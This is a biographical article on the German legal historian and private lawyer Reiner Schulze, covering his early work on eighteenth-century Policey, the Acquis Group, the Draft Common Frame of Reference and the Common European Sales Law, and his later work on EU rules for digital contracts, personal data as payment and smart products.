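# Reiner Schulze: career and work in European private law

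## From legal history to the Münster chair, 1968 to 2001

Reiner Schulze (born 6 October 1948) is a German legal historian and private lawyer. His early work was on the statutes of early modern Brandenburg. He held the chair of German and European Civil Law at the University of Münster from 1994 until he retired from it in 2017. In later years he has co-written and edited work on liability for harm caused by artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and on contracts that people make with the help of such systems.

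Schulze's historical work dealt with how states make law and with what Europe's legal systems have in common. In the 1990s he carried those interests over to the private law of the European Union (EU), and when EU law-makers turned to digital goods and then to AI, he already knew the contract and compensation rules that they wanted to adapt. Matthias Lehmann, who has worked with him on two large projects in business law, adds that temperament played a part. In Janssen and Schulte-Nölke's *Researches in European Private Law and Beyond* (2020), a volume for Schulze's seventieth birthday, Lehmann writes that a historian's training helps Schulze to tell lasting developments from fads, and that he welcomes change because he sees law as something that evolves. Birthday volumes are meant to honour their subject, and both editors of this one are his former students, but the order of his topics fits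 Lehmann's description.

### Private law, civil codes and directives

Private law is the law between private parties, chiefly contract, property and compensation for harm. It determines, for example, whether a buyer can return a washing machine that arrives broken. In most of continental Europe, the core of this law is in a civil code, one large statute that sets out the field systematically. France has had its Code civil since 1804, Germany its Bürgerliches Gesetzbuch (BGB) since 1900, and Italy its present Codice civile since 1942.

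From roughly the thirteenth century to the eighteenth, European lawyers studied the same Roman law, the *ius commune*, whether they were in Bologna, Prague, Cologne or Kraków. (The Latin means "common law", but this is unrelated to the common law of England.) National codes then gave each state its own text, with its own courts and professors to explain it, and legal scholarship became national too. Salvatore Patti, an Italian private lawyer and friend of Schulze's whose tribute opens the birthday volume, traces the codes to a liberal wish for certainty: the state fixed the rules for dealings between people, and people could rely on them.

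In 1957, the founders of the European Economic Community mainly wanted a common market without internal barriers. Werro (2004) recalls in *Vers un code européen des contrats* that nobody then thought of taking private law away from the nations. People only gradually came to see the differences between national private laws as a burden on the market. A firm that sells in six countries must deal with six contract laws. The Community's usual remedy was the directive, an EU law that sets a result which each member state must reach through its own national law. The 1993 directive on unfair contract terms, for example, requires that consumers not be bound by unfair terms in standard contracts, but largely leaves each parliament to decide how to write that into national law.

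Directives fit badly into codes because, as Patti explains, a code is a system, while a directive serves one purpose, such as removing unfair terms or protecting the buyer of consumer goods. The codes also treat the parties to a contract as equals, at least formally, whereas the directives are based on the idea that one of them is weak and needs protection. So each legislature had to decide where to put the new material. France kept the rules on unfair terms and consumer sales outside its civil code. Italy put some of them in the Codice civile without much coordination, and later moved them to a separate consumer code. Germany chose the harder option of rebuilding part of the BGB around them, in a reform that came into force on 1 January 2002. It had already put definitions of "consumer" and "entrepreneur" near the front of the code.

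Some scholars concluded that Europe needed common rules. Basedow (1998), in *Un droit commun des contrats pour le Marché commun*, described the Community's contract legislation as piecemeal and not very coherent, and argued for a Community-level codification to coordinate it. He also rejected the traditional view that harmonisation for the market should stop at mandatory rules, which parties cannot contract out of. Schulze belonged to the generation that took up this programme, though he came to it through legal history.

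### Berlin, Frankfurt and the science of good order

Schulze studied law at the Free University of Berlin from 1968 to 1973, according to the CV in Academia Europaea's *Reiner Schulze*. In 1973 he passed the first of Germany's two state law examinations, which students take at the end of university study. He took his doctorate at Frankfurt in 1976 and passed the second examination in 1978. The second examination follows a practical traineeship in courts, public offices and law firms, and qualifies a person to become a judge or practise at the bar.

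Schulze completed his habilitation at Frankfurt in 1983 and became a *Privatdozent*, a scholar with the right to teach independently. The habilitation is a qualification after the doctorate, normally awarded for a second large piece of research, and it traditionally opens the way to a professor's chair. The German Research Foundation funded the work from 1980 to 1982, according to the biography in Universidad Carlos III de Madrid's *Reiner Schulze*.

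His dissertation was about "police" legislation in the Mark Brandenburg, the territory around Berlin. He returned to the subject in a 1982 book, *Policey und Gesetzgebungslehre im 18. Jahrhundert* ("Policey and the theory of legislation in the eighteenth century"). In the preface, he credits the idea for both studies to Gerhard Dilcher, a legal historian who had run a Berlin seminar on the history of legislation. He does not call the book his habilitation thesis in the preface, and his official CVs list the habilitation without a title.

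Schulze, drawing on the historian Franz-Ludwig Knemeyer, distinguishes several uses of the early modern German word *Policey*, which had little to do with policemen. It could mean a state of good order, the community that ought to have such order, or the means of achieving it, above all rulers' commands. Chancery officials mostly used it for the order and the commands. Scholars, thinking of the Greek *politeia*, more often meant the community. A "policed" nation could also mean a well-mannered one.

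In practice, the word also separated most of a ruler's domestic business from that of the courts, long before Montesquieu's followers taught the separation of powers. Governments could then take on tasks that had no place in older legal thinking, which was built around judges and lawsuits. Under absolutism, the same distinction kept those tasks out of the courts' reach.

Schulze's main subject is the exchange of ideas between two academic fields, the science of *Policey* and the theory of legislation. A ruler kept good order mainly by issuing commands, so anyone who taught *Policey* was also teaching how to make rules. Theorists of legislation dealt with more than the law applied in courts. They included grants and burdens for single cases, because the idea that a statute must be general and stable was not yet accepted.

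In the mid-eighteenth century, writers such as Johann Heinrich Gottlob von Justi had a model of a state that regulated through individual statutes, changed them often and needed a permanent science to keep the system in order. They justified the rules less by religion and more by reason and the purposes of the state. Towards 1800, writers revived the idea of a natural sphere of freedom and drew on the physiocrats, economists who thought that trade and farming followed a natural order. They called for codes and for general, stable statutes. Schulze argues that "enlightened absolutism", the label later historians gave the period, was more a goal and an illusion of many thinkers than a political reality.

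In the older model, single measures stood beside a body of law with quite different aims. Each measure had its own purpose and could be revised quickly. Patti describes directives and civil codes in much the same way. Whether or not Schulze had this parallel in mind in 1982, he had spent years working on a kind of law-making that most private lawyers ignored.

### Trier and the turn to Europe

His first academic post was as a researcher under Dilcher at Frankfurt, starting in 1979. The University of Münster's *Professor Dr. Reiner Schulze* says the post ended in 1980, while the Academia Europaea says 1983. The research grant may explain the difference. From 1984 to 1988 he temporarily filled chairs in Konstanz, Frankfurt, Regensburg and Trier, a common stage for German scholars who have the habilitation but no chair. In 1989 Trier appointed him professor of civil law and of German and modern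 European legal history.

At Trier, Schulze's work on legal history became comparative. Since 1990 he has edited a book series on European legal and constitutional history, *Schriften zur Europäischen Rechts- und Verfassungsgeschichte*, with Elmar Wadle and Reinhard Zimmermann. He edited the first volume, *Deutsche Rechtswissenschaft und Staatslehre im Spiegel der italienischen Rechtskultur*, which came from a conference on how German legal scholarship was seen in Italy in the second half of the nineteenth century. A later volume, *Rheinisches Recht und Europäische Rechtsgeschichte*, came out of a research centre at Trier and dealt with the law of the Rhineland. Parts of that region kept Napoleon's civil code until 1900. French private law was therefore in force on German soil for most of a century, which makes the Rhineland an especially good case for studying European legal history within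 one country.

Another of Schulze's projects concerned the origins of European Community law. Jacoby's *Allgemeine Rechtsgrundsätze* (1997), a Trier dissertation on general principles of law in European legal history, grew out of it. By then Schulze was studying the EU itself as a legal historian.

### History and comparison together

Patti's admiring account of Schulze's method is the fullest. According to Patti, Schulze chose a programme of historical and comparative research that begins with the *ius commune* and aims to build a European private law. Patti quotes Schulze's reason for joining the two disciplines, which is that comparing laws, as most scholars now understand it, always includes studying how they developed and so requires history. Patti also praises Schulze for not assuming in advance that his own country's rule is the better one.

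A practical example is the limitation period, the time a creditor has to enforce a claim. Once it has run out, the debtor can refuse to pay. Germany and France both used to have a general period of thirty years. Germany cut it to three years in its 2002 reform, and France to five in 2008. Three years is also the general period in the Draft Common Frame of Reference, a set of academic model rules for European private law from 2008 and 2009.

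The classic textbooks of Aubry and Rau in France and Santoro-Passarelli in Italy explained limitation as a way of bringing the facts and the law into line. Patti grants that this is true, but it leaves out whose interests are at stake, so he looks at what changed as the periods became shorter. Under the long periods, a seller could wait for years before demanding the price, and an owner could leave land idle without fear that somebody else would acquire it by possession. Under the short ones, the debtor is free after a few years, and a person who uses the land gains an advantage over an owner who does nothing. The reform therefore moved protection from the holder of a right to the person on the other side, although it looks like a technical adjustment.

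The example is Patti's own, not Schulze's. He attributes the shorter periods to the quicker pace of modern dealings, and notes that the Italian legislature had already acted on that reason in 1942. But business in Germany was not slow during the sixty years before Germany followed, so something else must explain the timing. The European projects are an obvious candidate.

Common rules are harder to achieve for good faith, the duty to deal honestly and fairly. Patti argues that the principle often makes national laws diverge, even though it is old, flexible and included in the directive on unfair terms. Judges applying such an open clause interpret it according to their own legal traditions, even when the wording is shared. He also cites Hein Kötz's point that many British lawyers find the phrase "good faith and fair dealing" unfamiliar or even unacceptable.

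The wording did have an effect in Italy, where courts seldom relied on good faith before European law arrived and now do so routinely. Italy's highest civil court also revived the related idea of abuse of rights. In a well-known case, it sided with car dealers against Renault, which had ended their contracts under clauses that let it do so at will. European law had changed Italian law, though not necessarily in a direction that a German or French court would have taken.

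Schulze saw more common ground to build on. In a passage that Patti quotes, he points to the many general principles that the European Court of Justice has formulated, in particular from constitutional traditions common to the member states. The two views are partly compatible, because a single court can draw shared principles from differing laws and hundreds of national courts can still interpret the same principle differently. Anyone drafting common rules would want to know in advance which words courts might interpret differently, and that requires some knowledge of their history.

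### Münster, the journals and the Centre

In 1994 Schulze moved to Münster, where he directed the Institute for Legal History and, from 1997, also the Institute for International Business Law. From 1996 to 2005 he was also a judge at the Higher Regional Court in Hamm, the region's court of appeal. German law professors can hold such a post alongside a chair. The University of Miskolc in Hungary awarded him an honorary doctorate in 1998.

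He co-edited two journals, one in each of his two fields. The *Zeitschrift für Europäisches Privatrecht*, a quarterly on European private law, dates from 1993, according to the Max Planck Institute for Comparative and International Private Law. Schulze edited it with Jürgen Basedow, Uwe Blaurock, Axel Flessner and Zimmermann, and he was still an editor when they announced the *ZEuP-Preis 2017*, the journal's prize for students. A later list of editors does not include him.

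The other journal, the *Zeitschrift für Neuere Rechtsgeschichte*, covers modern legal history. It began in 1979 with five editors, none of them Schulze, according to a 1982 notice from the International Association of Law Libraries. He had joined by 2011, when the editors were Brauneder, Hofer and colleagues (2011), was still an editor in 2014, and has since left. The journal's stated purpose, which could also describe his own approach, is to bring out what legal history means for the present and to set German developments beside the European tradition.

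Münster's professors of civil law founded the Centre for European Private Law (Centrum für Europäisches Privatrecht) on 5 December 1997, with Schulze as executive director. It was a joint research unit of their chairs rather than a separate institute. The founders wanted research into the foundations of European private law and more teaching on it. The Centre built up a library and held seminars and lectures for judges, practising lawyers and civil servants as well as academics and students. According to the Centre, these events approached their subjects through either harmonisation or comparison and history. Lehmann credits Schulze with putting Münster "firmly on the map" of the discipline by founding the Centre. It gave him a base for his contract-law projects of the following decade, including his work in the Acquis Group, a network of scholars who drew general contract principles from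 EU legislation.

Schulze ran the Centre until 2012. His successor, Sebastian Lohsse, is a specialist in Roman law who moved from Bonn to a chair at Münster that year, according to the University of Münster's *Prof. Dr. Sebastian Lohsse*. Schulze remained a director, one of twenty by 2019. The Centre's *Veranstaltungskalender Sommersemester 2019* lists an evening talk on the lawsuit that the nineteenth-century jurist Rudolf von Jhering fought against his own maid, and a July workshop on blockchain. In May, Schulze, Lohsse and Dirk Staudenmayer of the European Commission held one of the Münster Colloquia, their conferences on EU law and the digital economy. The university's research portal, in its entry *Centre for European Private Law*, now lists the Centre as ended but gives no date.

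## Common rules for European contracts, 2002 to 2017

### The Acquis Group

The Principles of European Contract Law, a set of common European contract rules, were already in print by the end of the 1990s. A group of comparative lawyers around the Danish scholar Ole Lando had started work on them in the early 1980s. They compared the contract laws of the member states, looked for a shared answer to each question and, where the laws diverged too far, chose the solution they thought best. Schulte-Nölke (2008) recalls in *From the Acquis Communautaire to the Common Frame of Reference* that specialists in Community law were somewhat disappointed with the result. Lando's group had left out nearly all the private law that the Community itself had made, including the rules on distance selling, discrimination and a consumer's right to withdraw from a contract. Schulte-Nölke does not blame the group,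 since most of the directives came after 1985.

Schulze had been coordinating an EU-funded research network on common principles of European private law since 1997, with seven partner universities, including Barcelona and Turin. In September 2001 experts met in Trier to discuss the contract law in directives, and he and Hans Schulte-Nölke edited the papers. In 2002 scholars from almost every member state formed the European Research Group on Existing EC Private Law, known as the Acquis Group. (The *acquis communautaire*, or *acquis*, is the body of EU law already in force. "EC" stands for the European Community, which the EU absorbed in 2009.) Schulze had done preparatory work for the group and set out its programme in print, but he did not hold its leading posts. Grigoleit and Tomasic (2012), in *Acquis Principles*, name Schulte-Nölke as coordinator and Gianmaria Ajani as speaker.

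The group presented its first results in January 2003, and Schulze, Ebers and Grigoleit (2003) published them in *Informationspflichten und Vertragsschluss im Acquis communautaire*. In his introduction, Schulze explained why he did not want to rely mainly on comparing national laws. Principles that scholars find this way are not EU law and do not rest on it. They can have persuasive authority only if lawyers in the member states recognise them as common ground, and he expected such recognition to become harder to achieve as drafters moved from abstract principles to precise rules. Two competing drafts already showed the difficulty. Northern and central European lawyers could find their traditions in Lando's principles, while a draft code from an academy in Pavia, under Giuseppe Gandolfi, had a more Italian and French character.

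Acquis research starts from existing EU law and looks for the general principles behind it. Where that law gives no answer, Schulze would turn next to the United Nations convention on international sales, because it applies in most member states and was the model for the EU's 1999 directive on consumer sales. He also argued on policy grounds that a solution common to the national laws is not necessarily right for the Community, because national parliaments make contract law for economies that are already integrated, whereas Community law has to bring integration about.

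In February 2003 the European Commission published an action plan that called for a "common frame of reference", a set of shared principles and terms for contract law, and raised the idea of an optional European contract law. The Commission wanted scholars to do the preparatory work.

### Withdrawal: one rule from several directives

A right of withdrawal lets a consumer cancel a contract within a short period without giving a reason. Mankowski (2012), in *Right of Withdrawal*, explains that several directives granted this right for different purposes. The 1985 directive on doorstep selling protected people taken by surprise by a salesman. The 1997 directive on distance selling dealt with customers who order from a catalogue and cannot examine the goods first. A third directive covered timeshares in holiday homes. The withdrawal period was at least seven days for doorstep sales, at least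 seven working days for distance sales and ten days for timeshares, and these periods did not all start at the same moment.

The first step in Schulze's programme was to make an inventory of the treaties, the legislation and the case law of the European Court of Justice, which here meant collecting these provisions. The second was to compare the separate acts for common structures and contradictions. The common structure here was fairly clear, since the consumer needs no reason to withdraw and the business must tell the consumer that the right exists. The different withdrawal periods were harder to defend, because it is not obvious why a timeshare buyer should need three more days than someone who signs a contract on the doorstep.

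To choose a single period, the group looked at national law after all. Most of the directives set only a minimum, which left member states free to be more generous. Several states had chosen fourteen days, and the group adopted that figure. Schulte-Nölke cites this as an example of going slightly beyond what a directive requires.

The drafters then had to decide how widely each rule should apply. They used what Schulte-Nölke calls a "plausibility test", asking whether a rule would still be rational in a more general setting and judging this from their experience of their own legal systems. They were cautious about withdrawal. In the *Text of the Acquis Principles*, the general articles apply to any "party" with a statutory right of withdrawal, and separate articles determine who has such a right. One of these covers both doorstep and distance selling, and another covers timeshares. The general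 articles therefore standardise how people use the right without extending it to anyone new.

A small team wrote each draft, and a drafting committee and a terminology committee revised it. The full group of more than fifty members then discussed it at one of its twice-yearly meetings and voted on it.

If a customer orders a coat by telephone, the finished rule allows her to withdraw until fourteen days after the coat arrives, or longer if the seller is late in telling her about this right. She can withdraw simply by sending the coat back, and the seller must refund her within thirty days. She owes nothing for trying it on. If she wears it to work for a week, she must pay for the loss in value, unless the seller never gave her proper notice of her right to withdraw. Even without that notice, the right ends one year after the contract is made.

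The one-year limit was bold because the Court of Justice had refused, in the *Heininger* case of 2001, to let German law impose such a limit on doorstep customers who had not learned of their right. Grigoleit and Tomasic count the rule among the group's very few attempts to improve on existing law.

The Commission proposed a new consumer rights directive in 2008, and Grigoleit and Tomasic think the group's work influenced the proposal's withdrawal rules. Schulze was one of seven drafters of the group's response, *Position Paper on the Proposal for a Directive on Consumer Rights* (Dannemann, Rochfeld and colleagues, 2009), which strongly supported the aim of revising the consumer acquis. *Directive 2011/83/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (European Union, 2011) replaced the doorstep and distance selling directives and put both kinds of contract under one withdrawal chapter,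 with a period of fourteen days. A consumer who is not told about the right now has twelve more months, which is close to the limit the group had proposed.

### The objection of Jansen and Zimmermann

*Restating the Acquis Communautaire?* (2008), by Nils Jansen and Schulze's co-editor Reinhard Zimmermann, is the best-known attack on the project. It argues that the group went beyond restating or tidying up existing law and to a significant extent drafted rules that it thought desirable, and that the decisions behind them were "political". Jansen and Zimmermann saw a risk that private law would turn into a form of regulation. They also held that the acquis, with its few consumer directives, is too patchy a basis for general contract law. In their view, it is not a coherent system of contract law and cannot stand apart from the *acquis commun*, the legal heritage that the national laws share.

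Withdrawal is a fairly easy case for the group because several directives dealt with much the same thing. The general duty to give information in its Acquis Principles is much harder to defend. Article 2:201 requires each party, before the contract, to give the other the information about the goods or services that the other can reasonably expect. Grigoleit and Tomasic trace this duty to the consumer sales directive, under which the quality a buyer can demand depends partly on what the seller has said about the goods. The group derived a duty to disclose from this rule and extended it to contracts between two businesses and between two private people. But a rule about goods that do not match their description is little guide to what a seller must volunteer, and two firms bargaining with their own lawyers hardly need the same protection as a consumer. Grigoleit and Tomasic call the example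 "particularly alarming". Grigoleit knew the project well, having edited the 2003 volume with Schulze.

In his reply, Schulte-Nölke calls the existing law "a rather holey patchwork" and accepts that doubts about building a system on it are justified. But he says that the group offered its principles as a guide to the existing law, not as the best possible rules, with a commentary under each article to show which directives it was based on. Where the directives did not cover a point, the group either left a gap, as it did for the validity of contracts, or borrowed a "grey rule" from another set of principles. An annex to the Acquis Group's *Principles of the Existing EC Contract Law (Acquis Principles)* (2009) lists the borrowed rules. Grigoleit and Tomasic object that the labelling was incomplete, and point to the article on the measure of damages.

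Schulze had addressed the patchiness of EU legislation in 2003. He admitted that it had developed sector by sector, but thought that legal scholars still had to consider its overall structure. He argued that making a mass of statutes and judgments more coherent had always been a central task of national legal scholarship, and that the EU's legal order needed the same work. He never claimed that EU law covered the whole of contract law, and he wrote that acquis research and the comparison of national laws "do not exclude but complement each other".

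That is a reasonable answer to the charge of patchiness. Riesenhuber's *System and Principles of EC Contract Law* supports it with a detailed study of the same example, concluding that the scattered rules on withdrawal can well be understood as parts of a system. But it does not answer the charge of politics, because somebody had to decide that an uninformed consumer loses the right to withdraw after a year, and systematic reading could not have produced that number. The method worked best where several directives agreed and the group had only to settle the details. The critics had the stronger argument where the method extended a single consumer rule to everyone.

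### The Draft Common Frame of Reference

The Acquis Group was one of two main teams behind the Draft Common Frame of Reference (DCFR) of 2008 and 2009. The other was the Study Group on a European Civil Code, founded in 1998 on Christian von Bar's initiative. According to the Max-EuP encyclopedia entry *Study Group on a European Civil Code* (2012), the Study Group considered itself the successor of Lando's commission.

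The Acquis Principles entered the DCFR rather late, mainly in its second book, on general contract law. The chapters on discrimination, pre-contractual duties and withdrawal draw heavily on them, as do the rules on unfair terms. The editors often changed the wording. For instance, the Acquis Principles require standard terms to be in plain, intelligible language, but the article sets no sanction for breaching this duty. The DCFR keeps the duty and adds that, in a consumer contract, a court may treat a term as unfair solely because it is unclear. The Acquis Group, in turn, took its grey rule on offer and acceptance from the DCFR.

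Schulze held a symposium on the draft at Münster in December 2007. The resulting book, *Common Frame of Reference and Existing EC Contract Law* (Schulze 2008), examines how far a common frame of reference can and should reflect existing EU law, and how far the draft already did. Schulze had reservations about the draft, even though his group had helped to produce it. In *From the Draft Common Frame of Reference towards European Contract Law Rules*, Schulze and Wilhelmsson accept that it may be useful for academic discussion but say that it cannot serve as European contract law rules.

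Schulze and Wilhelmsson's main complaint is about the DCFR's structure. Parts of it follow the model of a law of obligations, a category familiar to German lawyers that groups contracts with other sources of legal duties, such as causing harm or receiving money by mistake. They thought this would make the text harder to accept, for reasons of legal culture and politics. They wanted a narrower set of contract rules that drew on Lando's principles, the Acquis Principles and the DCFR.

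The critics of the Acquis Principles had a different objection to the DCFR. In *Revision des Verbraucher-acquis* (2011), Eidenmüller, Faust, Grigoleit, Jansen, Zimmermann and others complained that the DCFR took over the consumer directives almost without criticism. They feared that the optional contract law then in preparation would do the same.

### The Common European Sales Law

A Commission expert group published its draft of that optional law in May 2011, and Grigoleit and Tomasic found that it kept most of the acquis-based rules. In October the Commission proposed the Common European Sales Law (CESL). It would have been a second sales law, identical in every member state, which the parties to a cross-border sale could choose instead of a national one. A Portuguese shop, for example, could have sold to customers in Finland and Poland on the same terms. The CESL was much closer than the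 DCFR to the narrower kind of text that Schulze and Wilhelmsson had asked for.

Schulze edited *Common European Sales Law (CESL)*, an article-by-article commentary on the proposal, in a format that German lawyers normally reserve for statutes in force. He also spent March to August 2014 in Madrid on a project about what the CESL could offer to contract law outside Europe. According to the project description from the Universidad Carlos III de Madrid, he planned to examine its inclusion of consumers and the "digital world", and the role of standardised contracts in an age of mass contracting. The UN sales convention of 1980 excludes consumer purchases and predates digital products, so he had reason to think that the CESL could be useful beyond the EU.

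Some provisions of the proposal also reflected the group's habit of generalising. Article 23 covered information that one trader must give another, and Article 86 covered unfair terms between traders.

Opposition from member states blocked the proposal. The Commission had based it on the EU's power over the internal market, which requires the support of only a majority of governments. Critics, including the German Bundestag, doubted that this power covers an optional law that leaves national laws unchanged. There were also practical objections. A second contract law alongside each national one might confuse the consumers it was meant to reassure, and those who accepted it could lose stricter protection under their national law. Ministers from France, Germany, the United Kingdom, Austria, the Netherlands and Finland eventually stated their opposition in a joint letter, which Schulze's journal,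 the *Zeitschrift für Europäisches Privatrecht*, reprinted in 2015. By then the Commission had announced that it would give up the proposal in its existing form. It turned to narrower directives on digital content and the sale of goods.

The drafts still had some effect. In the birthday volume that Janssen and Schulte-Nölke edited, Patti argues that France's reform of its Code civil followed the direction set by the European projects, as Germany's reform had partly done. If he is right, national parliaments chose to adopt some of what their governments would not accept from the EU.

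### Business law and the books

Lehmann, in the same volume, concluded from the resistance that further bold steps in general private law seemed unlikely, so it made sense to try business law. He pointed out that many firms in the EU chose Swiss or English law for their contracts with each other, although Switzerland was outside the EU and the United Kingdom was about to leave. His proposal also has precedents in Germany, which had a common commercial code decades before its civil code, and in seventeen African states, which now share business law while keeping their own civil laws.

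Lehmann and Schulze edited a commentary, *International and European Business Law*, planned to cover eight fields. The first volumes cover subjects such as commercial, financial services, company and labour law, and later ones were to add consumer law, intellectual property and competition. Each volume explains the main texts of its field article by article. The editors included international conventions on transport and the banks' standard rules on documentary credits because these govern business in the single market as much as EU legislation does.

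The second project was a European Business Code, an attempt to combine the EU's scattered business law in one text. Schulze has sat on its committee since 2017, according to the University of Münster. Six governments had already objected to optional sales rules, and a whole code would require governments to accept more. But it would affect fewer of the family, property and consumer rules that states protect most closely.

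The EUI Library, at the European University Institute in Florence, lists more than forty titles that he wrote or edited, most of them collections by several authors. Three books show best how he worked:

- The *Handkommentar* on the German Civil Code, which he edits, explains the whole code section by section in a single volume. Lehmann counts eighteen commentaries on that code, some of which fill a shelf. This one is for readers who need a quick and reliable answer, students included.
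- *European Contract Law*, a textbook with the Polish scholar Fryderyk Zoll, presents EU contract law as a legal order of its own that exists beside the national ones and depends on them in places. Zoll also belonged to the Acquis Group and had defended its principles in print, and the book applies the group's approach to teaching.
- *Auf dem Weg zu einem Europäischen Privatrecht* ("Towards a European private law", 2012) collects essays from twenty years. André Janssen, its editor, writes in the introduction that European private law would not look as it does without Schulze. The essays include his work on general principles of law, the subject that links his history to his contract law.

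### Offices, honours and retirement

Schulze was a founding member of the European Law Institute (ELI), an independent association that drafts proposals for European law, and joined its Council in 2011. From March 2012 to March 2013 he was president of the European Law Faculties Association. He has chaired the German group of the Association Henri Capitant, a society of civil law lawyers based in France, since 2010, and Patti credits him with a decisive part in founding the group. He had joined the supervisory board of the European Centre of Tort and Insurance Law in Vienna in 2000.

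His first honour was the Miskolc doctorate in 1998. Spain's Real Academia de Jurisprudencia y Legislación made him an honorary member in 2012, and the Accademia Nazionale dei Lincei in Rome made him a foreign member in 2015. The Academia Europaea elected him in 2016. Its entry on him also lists him as an officer of the Dutch Order of Orange-Nassau, for services to the association of German and Dutch jurists, but gives no date. Friends and colleagues met in the castle at Osnabrück in October 2018 to mark his seventieth birthday, and their contributions were published in the 2020 volume.

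Schulze gave up the Münster chair in March 2017, after twenty-three years. By then he was working on the digital contract rules that had replaced the CESL.

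## Digital contracts and data, 2015 to 2026

Schulze's digital work grew out of the CESL, whose rules on digital content, such as downloaded films and software, were part of his 2014 project in Madrid. The Commission kept the subject when it gave up the CESL. In December 2015 it proposed one directive on contracts for digital content and another on online and other distance sales of goods. Both became law in May 2019, as the Digital Content Directive and the Sale of Goods Directive. Lohsse, Schulze and Staudenmayer (2020) point out in *Data as Counter-Performance* that the directives use some of the CESL's provisions as a model. Unlike the CESL, which was optional for traders, the directives are the basis for national laws that traders must follow when they deal with consumers.

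### The Münster Colloquia

Two months before the Commission published those proposals, Schulze and Dirk Staudenmayer held a two-day meeting at Münster on 3D printing, the sharing economy and the Internet of Things (everyday devices with a network connection). Staudenmayer, an honorary professor at Münster, headed the contract law unit in the Commission's justice department for much of the series. The programme, the University of Münster's *Digital Revolution* (2015), lists a state secretary from the German justice ministry as the opening speaker and a member of the European Parliament on the second day's panel, alongside representatives of Microsoft and Vodafone.

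Sebastian Lohsse became the third organiser in 2016. University of Münster's *Münster Colloquia on EU Law and the Digital Economy* lists ten meetings up to November 2025, most of them on something that the EU institutions were then working on:

| Meeting | Subject | EU measure or plan |
|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Digital revolution and contract law | Digital Single Market Strategy |
| October 2016 | Supply of digital content | Digital content proposal |
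| May 2017 | Trading data | Communication on the data economy |
| April 2018 | Liability for robotics | Early talks on AI liability |
| May 2019 | Data as counter-performance | Digital Content Directive |
| June 2021 | Smart products | The two 2019 directives; product liability |
| November 2022 | Liability for AI | AI liability proposals |
| January 2024 | Private law and the Data Act | Data Act |
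| January 2025 | AI contracting | Possible rules on automated contracting |
| November 2025 | Model contract clauses | Data Act, Article 41 |

Some meetings coincided closely with the legislation they discussed. According to the programme for the second meeting, University of Münster's *Contracts for the Supply of Digital Content* (2016), speakers were asked which changes and additions the digital content proposal needed. The Parliament and the governments could still amend it at the time. The 2019 meeting ended three days before the EU adopted the directive. The Data Act came into force on 11 January 2024, the first day of the meeting about it.

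A meeting usually runs from one lunchtime to the next. Speakers give short papers (in 2016, five speakers shared ninety minutes), and then everybody discusses them. On the second day, Staudenmayer chairs a panel of officials, politicians and interest groups, and Schulze or Lohsse gives the concluding remarks. Nomos publishes the papers as a book, usually about a year later. The ninth volume, *AI-Contracting*, appeared in March 2026. There is no public sign of an eleventh meeting in 2026, but the university's page on the series is unreliable, since in July it still listed the November 2025 meeting as upcoming.

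Schulze signed long introductions to the 2020 and 2022 volumes jointly with Lohsse and Staudenmayer, a Commission official. The introductions are a good guide to Schulze's views on digital contracts, though they may not reflect his views alone.

### Paying with personal data

Suppose a woman opens an account with a video service that charges no money, and she gives the company her name, age and email address and lets it use them for advertising. The company earns money from her by selling advertisements to other businesses. According to Axel Metzger's chapter in the 2020 volume, however, lawyers used to treat the free service and her consent to data processing as two unrelated acts. The volume's introduction cites a 2014 German study in which 76% of internet users relied only or mainly on services that charge no money.

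The Digital Content Directive applies whether the consumer pays a price or provides personal data instead. Data does not count if the trader uses it only to supply the service or to comply with the law. If the video service is faulty, the woman can demand that the company fix it, and can end the contract if it does not. She has nearly the same remedies as a paying customer, except that there is no price to reduce.

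The Commission's proposal had called the data "counter-performance", the legal term for what one party gives in return for what it receives. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which advises the EU on privacy, objected that "personal data cannot be compared to a price, or money", because data protection is a fundamental right. It said there might be a market for personal data, as there is for human organs, but legislation should not endorse it. Supporters of the proposal replied that people already sell the use of their own image, although the right to one's image is also fundamental. They added that if the directive left data out, users who provided data instead of money would have no protection when a service was defective.

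Critics also worried that the directive would interfere with the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which lists the only grounds on which a company may process personal data. The reply was that consenting to data processing and accepting a contract are two separate legal acts, even if a consumer does both with one click.

The legislature kept the rule but dropped the word "counter-performance". Lohsse and colleagues write that the new wording "fails to disguise" what happens in practice. They also find the directive's repeated references to the GDPR exaggerated and attribute them to political compromise.

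The compromise did not settle what happens to the contract when someone withdraws consent to data processing, which the GDPR allows at any time. If the woman does so three months into a one-year contract, the company can no longer use her data for advertising, but it is unclear whether she keeps her account. The directive's preamble leaves this to national law.

Lohsse and his co-authors think that a user's right to withdraw consent does not necessarily prevent the contract from binding her. But nobody can force her to go on supplying data, so they ask whether the company could claim damages instead, which would make her pay for using a right that is meant to be free. They also mention the idea of an optional "enriched consent", which a user could not withdraw. This would give companies more certainty, but it would require changing a right that is currently mandatory. They do not settle these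 questions.

Germany answered the main question when it implemented the directive. Under section 327q of the BGB, in force since 2022, the contract remains valid after the user withdraws consent. The company can end a continuing contract without notice only if it would be unreasonable, given both sides' interests, to expect it to carry on. It cannot claim damages. In the example, the company could probably close the account, and the woman would owe it nothing.

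The introduction also considers a company that collects data in breach of the GDPR. If unlawfully obtained data could not count as payment, the user would not have paid and would lose her rights against the company, which would profit from its own breach. The introduction calls this result undesirable. It also questions whether a user always makes a contract, since she may not know that she is giving anything in return.

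They ask in their title whether all this amounts to a "Contract Law 2.0". They use the phrase for a new stage in existing contract law, and see no need for a separate law of data obligations. They argue that contract law coped with the industrial revolution and can adapt again. More surprisingly, they advise lawyers to solve specific problems step by step at this early stage, without concentrating too much on doctrine and traditional categories. This is more cautious than Schulze's position in 2003, when he wanted scholars to look for the overall structure of EU law, perhaps because there was still little digital contract law from which to build a structure.

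### Smart products

A smart product is a physical object with built-in software or a connection to a digital service. One example is a door lock that its owner opens with a phone. A manufacturer makes the lock, a shop sells it, and another company may supply the software. If the lock stops working after a year because nobody has updated the software, the buyer needs to know which of them is responsible.

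Under the Sale of Goods Directive, the shop is responsible for the software if the lock cannot work without it and the sales contract includes it. If the contract is unclear, the law presumes that the software is included. The shop remains responsible even if the buyer has also accepted a licence agreement with the software company. If she later downloads a separate app that the lock does not need, the Digital Content Directive applies to that app, and its supplier is responsible for it.

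The shop must also make sure she receives the updates needed to keep the lock in the condition the contract and the law require. This duty lasts as long as she can reasonably expect if the software is supplied once, and at least two years if the contract provides for a continuous digital service. The shop has to tell her about each update and warn her what may happen if she does not install it. If it has done so, it is not liable for a defect that results only from her failure to install the update.

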